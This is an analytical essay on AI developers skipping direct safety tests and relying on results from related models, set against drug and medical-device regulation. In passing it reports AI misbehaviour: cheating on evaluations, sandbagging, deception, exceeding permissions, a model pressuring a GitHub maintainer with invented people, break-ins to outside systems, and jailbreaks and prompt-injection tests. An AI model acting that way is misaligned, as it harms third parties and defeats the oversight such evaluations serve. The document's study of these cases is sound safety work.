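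But elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes the same conclusion to "evaluations of final checkpoints". It may have meant the general intelligence tests, or kept a sentence from an earlier card. A reviewer would need to ask OpenAI what it meant, because a direct test and an inference from a related model are different kinds of evidence.

OpenAI did rerun its biology and hacking tests. It ran the hacking tests with much more reasoning than customers would get, a sensible way to look for the model's full ability. The results include one of the better published demonstrations that one model is weaker than another. In 13 simulated network attacks, with 16 attempts at each, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded at least once in 12 scenarios and Instant in 10. Instant never succeeded in a scenario where Thinking had failed, which is more convincing evidence than a lower average would be.

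Instant was less capable, but its built-in safety training was also much weaker. The table shows how often each model's responses broke OpenAI's rules on a deliberately difficult set of biology prompts.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 18.7% | 51.9% |
| The model with automated monitors | 5.1% | 7.7% |

OpenAI ran the second test because it had noticed the poor results in the first. The monitors caught about 85% of Instant's violations and closed most of the gap with Thinking, but Instant still let through about 50% more than Thinking. OpenAI would have missed this if it had reused Thinking's safeguard results as well as its self-improvement rating. On hacking prompts, however, Instant gave safe responses more often than Thinking.

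### One hacking test for three models

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had never before given that rating to the smaller models in a family. It still had to establish that none of them had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which a model can break into well-defended systems without human help.

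OpenAI ran an open-ended test on Sol, in which the model could spend days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software and pursue many lines of investigation in parallel. Sol found promising flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete attack. OpenAI applied this result to Terra and Luna because they were smaller than Sol and scored lower on light tests, such as a set of hacking puzzles.

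The comparison depends on what stopped Sol. OpenAI said the main obstacle was judgement, meaning Sol's ability to choose which flaws deserved more work and turn them into usable attacks. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, tests part of this by having models turn known flaws into working attacks. Sol led there too, while Terra performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 and Luna about as well as GPT-5.4. The smaller models have not been tested on choosing between promising flaws. For OpenAI's conclusion to be wrong, they would have to be better than Sol at this skill despite being worse at the others. That seems unlikely, so the conclusion is probably sound.

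The outside evaluations in the card were also of Sol. In one, METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR did not consider the result robust. METR instead used other test results and incident reports from OpenAI to judge that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Anyone who extends that judgement to Terra and Luna also relies on that evidence.

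OpenAI treated all three models as High in biology as a precaution, and noted that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change that conclusion. The models exceeded its thresholds on three of four tests, two of which may no longer distinguish strong models from weak ones. Terra outscored Sol on one of the four tests, with 84.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The test has only 60 questions, so the difference could easily be chance. It didn't affect the decision, because all three models were rated High. But a developer that wanted to use Sol's results to clear Terra would have had to explain why Terra scored higher.

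Because all three models were rated High, their safeguards were especially important. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's protections against misuse for hacking. In every round it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, often within hours, though it had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

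The safeguards also differed between the models. OpenAI had trained separate classifiers to read the internal activity of Sol and Terra, but Luna had none, so a result for one model's safeguards did not automatically apply to the others.

OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August and assessed them again. *GPT 5 6 August Updates* explains that OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find their upper limit, and most safety behaviour at the lowest effort, which most users get. Using one setting for both would probably have understated the dangerous capabilities or made everyday behaviour look better than it is.

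### The biology tests that GPT-6 Luna skipped

The clearest case of a skipped demanding test came in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it in an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI did not require its Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level biology test. The High tests mostly measure whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory work, while the Critical tests measure skills related to designing new biological threats.

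The table combines figures from OpenAI's July and September cards. It omits one High test, on which the July text gives no score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 55.5% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| High: published lab protocols | 43.5% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| High: unpublished lab protocols | 48.0% | 45.3% | 38.6% |
| Critical: packaging of virus shells (threshold 0.600) | 0.529 | 0.534 | Skipped |
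| Critical: protein function (threshold 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.273 | Skipped |
| Critical: cell entry (threshold 0.75) | 0.43 | 0.463 | Skipped |
| Critical: virus and plasmid evolution (threshold 9.40, lower is stronger) | 11.35 | 12.9 | Skipped |

Luna does seem weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol at laboratory troubleshooting. If each question counts as one independent attempt, the one-sided 95% bounds used earlier put Luna just below GPT-5.6 Sol on the virology test and the unpublished protocols. On the published protocols, Luna could still be about 2 points better.

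It is less clear whether a model's rank on the High tests predicts its rank on the Critical tests. GPT-6 Sol scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the three High tests in the table, but slightly above it on two of the four Critical tests. These differences are small and may be noise, but they give no reason to think that a model that is worse at troubleshooting must also be worse at design.

OpenAI's decision looks reasonable, but the test thresholds give a better reason than the one it stated to expect that Luna would have stayed below the Critical level. All the larger models, including GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, fell short of that level on every test. The closest result was 0.534 against a threshold of 0.600. Luna would have to beat every larger model by a clear margin to cross any of the thresholds. OpenAI had also run three new Critical tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, the reference model, since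 July, so its results were up to date.

OpenAI did not reuse results on behaviour, and one test shows why that was wise. The models did a browsing task in an environment with a message board, where apparent fellow agents encouraged them to take unauthorized action. Of the runs in which a model found the board, Astra tried to communicate in 27% and GPT-6 Sol in 26%. But Astra never took the unauthorized action, whereas Sol took it in 11% of those runs. Measuring only communication would have missed this difference.

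### Dots, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra

A week later OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously, handle email and other apps, and often delegate work to other agents. They use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI applied Astra's biology and cybersecurity ratings to them without new capability tests. It did rerun tests of behaviour, monitoring and resistance to malicious instructions.

OpenAI ran substantial new tests. In one, it sent 500 simulated emails to a dot in each of 100 runs. About a third of the emails, 16,600 in total, were attacks, and none succeeded. Because there were only 100 runs, OpenAI can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of similar runs would include a successful attack.

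A new test of long sequences of tasks revealed a weakness that Astra's earlier results could not have shown. A dot had to work out which permissions applied as it moved from one task to the next. It moderately exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations, but a dot may handle far more than a dozen tasks for its owner.

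Reusing Astra's cybersecurity rating is easy to defend because Astra had already reached Critical, the top level, so no test result could have raised the rating. In biology, Astra was rated High, one level below Critical. At least one of OpenAI's Critical biology tests already gives the model a computer and web search, but OpenAI reports no biology tests with the longer time budgets and helper agents that dots have. Astra's results therefore show less about dots in biology than in cybersecurity.

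### When a small version change mattered

Later releases in 2026 suggest that it can be risky to assume one version resembles the last. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable but worse at staying within limits set by the user. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, OpenAI also found problems with deception and with turning to outside tools without permission. OpenAI withheld the model, but might have released it if the company had argued that the step from 6 to 6.1 was too small to change behaviour.

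OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol a day after it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. GPT-6.1 Sol did not share GPT-6.1 Astra's bad result. On a stress test of safe computer use, it failed 4.3% of the time, against 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol, and tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. GPT-6 Astra did better on both measures, failing 2.4% of the time and trying to get around warnings in 17.4% of cases. A reviewer could not have predicted from the version numbers alone which 6.1 model had improved.

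OpenAI also tested smaller updates separately. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Both include separate sections on jailbreaks and alignment.

In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol separately. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that only Astra reached the High threshold for self-improvement, even though the two models were very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts Sol within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark. Inferring Sol's self-improvement rating from Astra's because of these similar scores would have given the wrong rating.

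Both models reached Critical in cybersecurity. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had determined that GPT-6 Sol was below that level. A result from September would therefore have been a poor basis for a release in November, even though the two models belong to the same line and their version numbers differ by only 0.2.

The biology results are the closest thing to a test of the argument that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both High and Critical biology tests, so this time the company did not use weaker High scores as a reason to skip the Critical tests. According to Zvi, scores on the High tests fell slightly, while the Critical tests showed a little progress overall. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both gains and losses. Two experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with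 threats.

If Sequitur is right, a developer could see lower scores on its light tests just as the model was becoming more dangerous. Zvi suspects that Astra recognised some of the tests and underperformed. Alternatively, the evaluators may have measured different skills. In either case, lower scores on the High tests would have been a poor reason to skip the Critical ones.

### What each decision relied on

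Other developers have used the same arguments. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with the stronger Mythos 5. It also used one argument about automated research to cover Opus 4.6 and all less capable Anthropic models. Meta compared Code World Model with models that anyone could already download. The table sorts these cases and OpenAI's by the main argument for relying on other evidence.

| Argument | Case | What the developer did not test directly | Later check on the assumption |
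|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model has passed | GPT-5.5 Instant | AI self-improvement | None known |
| A stronger model has passed | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | Open-ended hacking of real software | None known |
| A stronger model has passed | GPT-6 Luna | Critical biology skills | None on Luna; GPT-6.2's mixed results raise doubts |
| A stronger model has passed | Claude Opus 5 | Part of its chemical and biological risk | None known |
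| A stronger model has passed | Claude models weaker than Opus 4.6 | Risk from automating research | METR found the argument inadequately supported |
| Small step from a tested model | o1 | Dangerous abilities of the final version | None known |
| Small step from a tested model | o3-pro | Effect of the extra computation | None known |
| Small step from a tested model | GPT-5-thinking-pro | Most safety measures apart from biology | None known |
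| Small step from a tested model | dots | Biology and hacking ability of the full product | None known |
| Assume the worst | GPT-5.6 family | Help to novices in a laboratory | None known |
| Adds little to what is available | Code World Model | Ability after retraining for harm | None known |

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 Pro and o1 pro are not in the table because OpenAI published too little to show which argument, if any, it relied on.

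There seems to be no public record of how often such comparisons are wrong. METR's review is the only direct challenge in the table, and it examined Anthropic's reasoning without running a missing test. None of the developers appears to have run a skipped test after release and published the result.

The lack of known failures is therefore weak evidence that the method works. Even if someone ran all eleven missing tests and found nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent). Developers could start to build a record by running the skipped test on a few randomly chosen released models, when no launch depends on the result.

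## How regulators and outside reviewers judge indirect evidence

Unlike AI developers, medical regulators have decades of experience accepting comparisons in place of full trials. The results have been good for some products and very bad for others.

### Copies of biological drugs

Biological drugs are large molecules, such as antibodies, that companies grow in living cells. A rival company can't reproduce one exactly, so after the patent expires it makes a *biosimilar*, a close copy that relies on the original's evidence of safety and benefit.

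For years the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expected the maker of a biosimilar, a close copy of a biological drug, to run a comparative efficacy trial. In such a trial, some patients take the copy, others take the original, and doctors compare how well the two groups do. The agency estimates that a trial takes one to three years and costs about $24 million. The FDA's October 2025 draft, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*, discusses when makers could do without it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA rethinks need for comparative efficacy studies for certain biosimilars*, expects that the agency may no longer routinely ask for the trial when the other evidence is strong enough.

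The trial is a surprisingly poor way to find differences between two drugs, because doctors usually give a dose at which a little more or less hardly changes the result. In a simple model,

share of the maximum effect = dose / (dose + k)

where *k* is the dose that gives half the maximum. At nine times *k*, the drug has 90% of its full effect. A copy that is 20% weaker acts like a dose of 7.2 times *k* and still has 88%. A laboratory test of how strongly the molecule binds to its target should show a 20% difference easily. If the effect is the share of patients who respond, a trial would need about 2,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gap.

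This works only for some drugs. According to Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025), the product must be highly purified, laboratory tests must characterise it well, and it must be feasible to study how the body absorbs and clears it. Scientists must also broadly understand which features of the molecule produce the benefit, or they could measure many features and miss the important one. The FDA may still want a trial for a drug that acts locally, such as one injected into the eye, because its level in the blood reveals little.

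The agency based these conditions partly on experience. It had assessed many earlier applications, and *FDA looks to simplify biosimilar development with new draft guidance* (Kartal Allen, 2025) reports that the agency will draw on that experience. An AI developer would similarly need results from both light and severe tests on a set of models before it could claim that the light tests predict the severe ones.

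The FDA's draft is not binding and covers only therapeutic proteins, although the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the agency will probably extend the approach. The European Medicines Agency had published a similar draft that April (Eckford, 2025, *FDA draft guidance on biosimilars offers “regulatory relief”*).

### Metal hips

Medical devices can also reach the American market by comparison, under weaker conditions. In a process called 510(k), a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the predicate may itself have come through 510(k), so comparisons can form long chains.

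According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, equivalence shows at most that a device adds no new hazard and works as well as its predicate, the existing device it is compared with. If the predicate is dangerous, the new device may be too. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that its maker has recalled. The FDA has interpreted terms such as "intended use" loosely enough to clear heavily altered devices as equivalent to old ones.

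The best-known failure is the ASR hip, an implant with a metal ball and a metal cup that Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy introduced in 2003. One version resurfaced the patient's own hip joint, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced it. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, both reached European patients through a substantial-equivalence clause. The FDA did not approve the resurfacing version, but it cleared the ASR XL through 510(k). In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced the ASR XL's chain of predecessors through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned because too many failed. No step in the chain required DePuy to test the finished hip in a clinical trial.

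The metal surfaces wore against each other and released particles into patients' blood. *Framing the failure of medical implants* notes that blood tests could show that a hip might be failing even when the patient felt no pain. Australia's joint registry, which tracks hip operations and repeat operations, reported high failure rates in 2007 and 2008. DePuy recalled the ASR hip in 2010. By then, about one in eight had needed replacing within five years.

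A modest trial could have caught this. If 4% of ordinary hip implants and 13% of ASR implants fail within five years, a trial with about 120 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, although it would take five years. The invented drug trial needed twenty times as many patients to detect something a laboratory test could show at once. So the more expensive test isn't always the more severe one, and a regulator has to ask which test would reveal the difference that matters.

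### Why AI is harder to compare

There is no agreed account of how the features AI developers measure lead to harm. Chemists can often explain why two antibodies with the same structure should have the same effect, but no comparable theory explains why two models with the same virology score should be equally useful to someone growing a virus.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic used the automation of AI research as an early proxy for the automation of other dangerous research. METR, which reviewed the report, thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing several scientific fields. Results from a model are also hard to extend to a product. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), warns that each step from model to system to several agents adds sources of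 variation.

Models can also differ sharply in the same situation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project on GitHub and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting malicious code. When Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Testing any one of these models would have poorly predicted the behavior of at least one of the others.

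An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a drug or a hip implant doesn't. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its August report, acknowledges that a model could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The FDA's method doesn't guard against this, because it assumes that the laboratory is measuring the same thing the patient will receive.

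AI has some advantages over medicine. Testers can run the finished product thousands of times without injuring anybody. And if two products share weights and differ only in their filters, the underlying model is identical, whereas a biosimilar's maker can never show that its active substance is identical to the original's.

### What Europe's AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the office's powers by article. The office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101). The office can also make a developer take a model off the market.

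Article 92 of the EU AI Act matters most for indirect evidence because it would let the AI Office run a test that the developer skipped. The office could run automated tests fairly quickly, but a human uplift trial would take it as long as anyone else. For the slowest tests, its practical choice is therefore to accept the evidence from similar models or to restrict the model while someone runs the test.

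The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright.

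The main duty a developer avoids by claiming similarity under the European code is outside evaluation, so some developers may have had to disclose such a claim to the office for the first time when they answered the safety questions. They have reason to answer carefully, because they can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply.

Four months into enforcement, the office does not appear to have fined any developer or published a decision accepting or rejecting a comparison. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the members who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the first three to six months of enforcement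 would probably set the tone for years.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also suggest when a company that modifies someone else's model should take on a developer's duties. The threshold is a modification that uses one third of the computation used to train the original. Computation is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. The fine-tuning described earlier, which made a well-behaved model recommend theft and violence, used a tiny fraction of that amount.

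### American laws on new and modified models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a large developer could rely entirely on another model's results, provided its published safety framework allows this and it doesn't mislead readers about the risk.

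The law also leaves the developer to decide what "substantially modified" means, and the developer's framework must explain how it decides. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Vague promises are therefore legally safer for the developer than precise ones. A company that promises a full assessment after every fourfold gain in effective compute can break the law by skipping one, but it would seldom be clearly in breach if it had promised only to assess "significant" changes.

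SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If Anthropic counted operations the way the law does, those models didn't need a transparency report, though the company publishes system cards anyway.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version it agreed on with the governor instead follows California in requiring developers to publish and report. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

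No federal rule requires developers to test a new model before release. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed a document at the White House promising to monitor their models and work with an independent auditor or evaluator, steps that NPR describes as voluntary. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), two senators introduced a bill that month that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

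The government can still stop a model by other means. In June it placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, and Anthropic suspended access until officials lifted the controls at the end of the month. But export controls don't set a standard of evidence that a developer can meet in advance.

### What METR could see

Most of the detailed judgements of indirect evidence have come from outside reviewers invited by the developers. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its access has heavily affected what it could conclude.

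METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic also argued that the same assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. It is good to judge such a comparison before a candidate model exists, when no release is waiting. METR saw drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions.

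METR's review of the February 2026 report found the case on automated research inadequately supported. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had reached their ceiling, so it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to assess Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey would have looked just as good if every respondent had thought the chance was 40%.

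Five people at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up with them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, and readers could not have learned it from the public report. METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if humans chose the direction and models did everything else.

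METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a dangerous field. An old reference model can have a record of public use, but a candidate has none before release, so an argument that needs three months of public use to be convincing can't justify the launch.

Reviewers' access varied even within a single report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. They could check whether its argument was coherent, but they could not independently find facts that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

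For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was over a small margin. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both sides could call that "less than 2", but with any reasonable allowance for error, the true figure could be 2 or higher. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group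 says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's reading in place of Anthropic's. METR at least had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material.

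Outside review can also turn up facts the developer has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts to give METR, it came across a set the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates that incident to January and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's record of behaviour was therefore incomplete for anyone who used it as a reference before August.

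### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei proposes, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Evaluators with that access could read the training records and look for undisclosed differences between a candidate model and its reference model.

The arrangements so far are narrower. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Six METR staff are to get "employee-like" access to Anthropic's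 premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. The pilots are short, evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to.

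| Evaluator | Company | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it |
| METR | Anthropic | Safety practices, with access to premises and researchers | Anthropic can withdraw the access |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only |
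| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

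Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so no evaluator would be responsible for noticing if OpenAI skipped a test that its framework required.

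SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the whole arrangement is flawed because METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to let it keep. The criticism about authority seems right, since Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal powers. KSL reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. As long as the company keeps inviting it, an outside reviewer can expose a bad comparison between models, even if it can't stop the release.

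### The questions, put to one candidate

Suppose a developer wants to release a mid-sized model without a laboratory uplift trial in biology. The developer reports in its file that the new model scored 58% on 400 laboratory troubleshooting tasks, while its August model, which is already on sale, scored 64%. All these figures are invented.

The reviewer should first identify the reference model by checking which model last took the most demanding safety test. Here that was the March model. The developer cleared the August model without that test, by comparing it with the March model. The March model is therefore the proper reference, and the 6-point gap in the file is irrelevant.

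In the March trial, 18 of 150 people succeeded with the model and 15 of 150 succeeded without it, a difference of 2 percentage points. By the one-sided 95% bound from earlier, the true difference could be as high as about 8 points. The developer had decided beforehand that a difference of 15 points would be unacceptable, which leaves a margin of about 7 points. The reviewer now needs to see how the candidate compares with the March model on the same 400 tasks.

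| Comparison | Candidate | Other model | Candidate's largest plausible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the August model, neither using tools | 58% | 64% | None (at least 3 points worse) |
| With the March model, neither using tools | 58% | 60% | 1 point |
| Candidate with its release tools, March model as in the trial | 66% | 60% | 9 points |

Nobody knows how many points in the trial correspond to one point on these tasks. The result in the second row is still strong, because the 7 spare points would cover the candidate's possible advantage even if each point on the tasks corresponded to 6 in the trial.

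The reviewer should then ask for every known difference between the two models, and how the developer looked for them. The file lists a newer training set. When asked, the developer adds that the finished product can search the web and work alone for eight hours, while people in the March trial had only a chat window. As the third row shows, the candidate could be 9 points ahead on the tasks with its tools, and the margin would then hold only if each of those points were worth less than about 0.8 points in the trial. The old trial therefore supports releasing the candidate only if those tools are unavailable for biology.

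A list of the tests the developer reran should give the exact model version used for each one. Suppose a developer submits results from twelve tests, nine run on the final model and three on a snapshot from five weeks earlier. In one of those three, the snapshot refused 96% of harmful biology requests. When the reviewer insists on a rerun, the final model refuses only 88%. The share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse has tripled, from 4% to 12%, so the developer has to fix the refusals or show that its filters can handle the increase.

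Before any more results arrive, the developer should write down a finding that would reverse its decision. If it won't accept any such rule, it has already decided to release. "Evidence of serious risk" is too vague. Most people in the March trial got stuck on growing cells, so a better rule is that both models attempt 60 tasks about that step and the developer runs the full trial if the candidate solves at least five more than the reference. If the candidate is really 20 percentage points better at that step, and the two models get different results on 30% of the tasks, the rule triggers the full trial about 97% of the time. If the models are equally good and get different results on 20% of the tasks, it triggers the trial about 10% of the time.

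The last question is what the developer will monitor after release and who will act on the findings. Suppose the model has 5 million biology conversations a month and one in 100,000 involves serious misuse, or 50 a month. The developer plans to review a random 1% of conversations, using a method that detects 80% of misuse. It will catch one case every two and a half months on average, and has a 30% chance of catching none in the first three months. Screening every conversation with the same method would catch about 40 cases a month.

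Detecting a problem does little good if nobody is required to act on it. The Australian registry reported the ASR's failures three years before the recall. The file should therefore name the person who can restrict the model and the number of cases at which they must do so. It should also list every other model that relies on the March trial, because a serious flaw in the March model would cast doubt on all of them at once.
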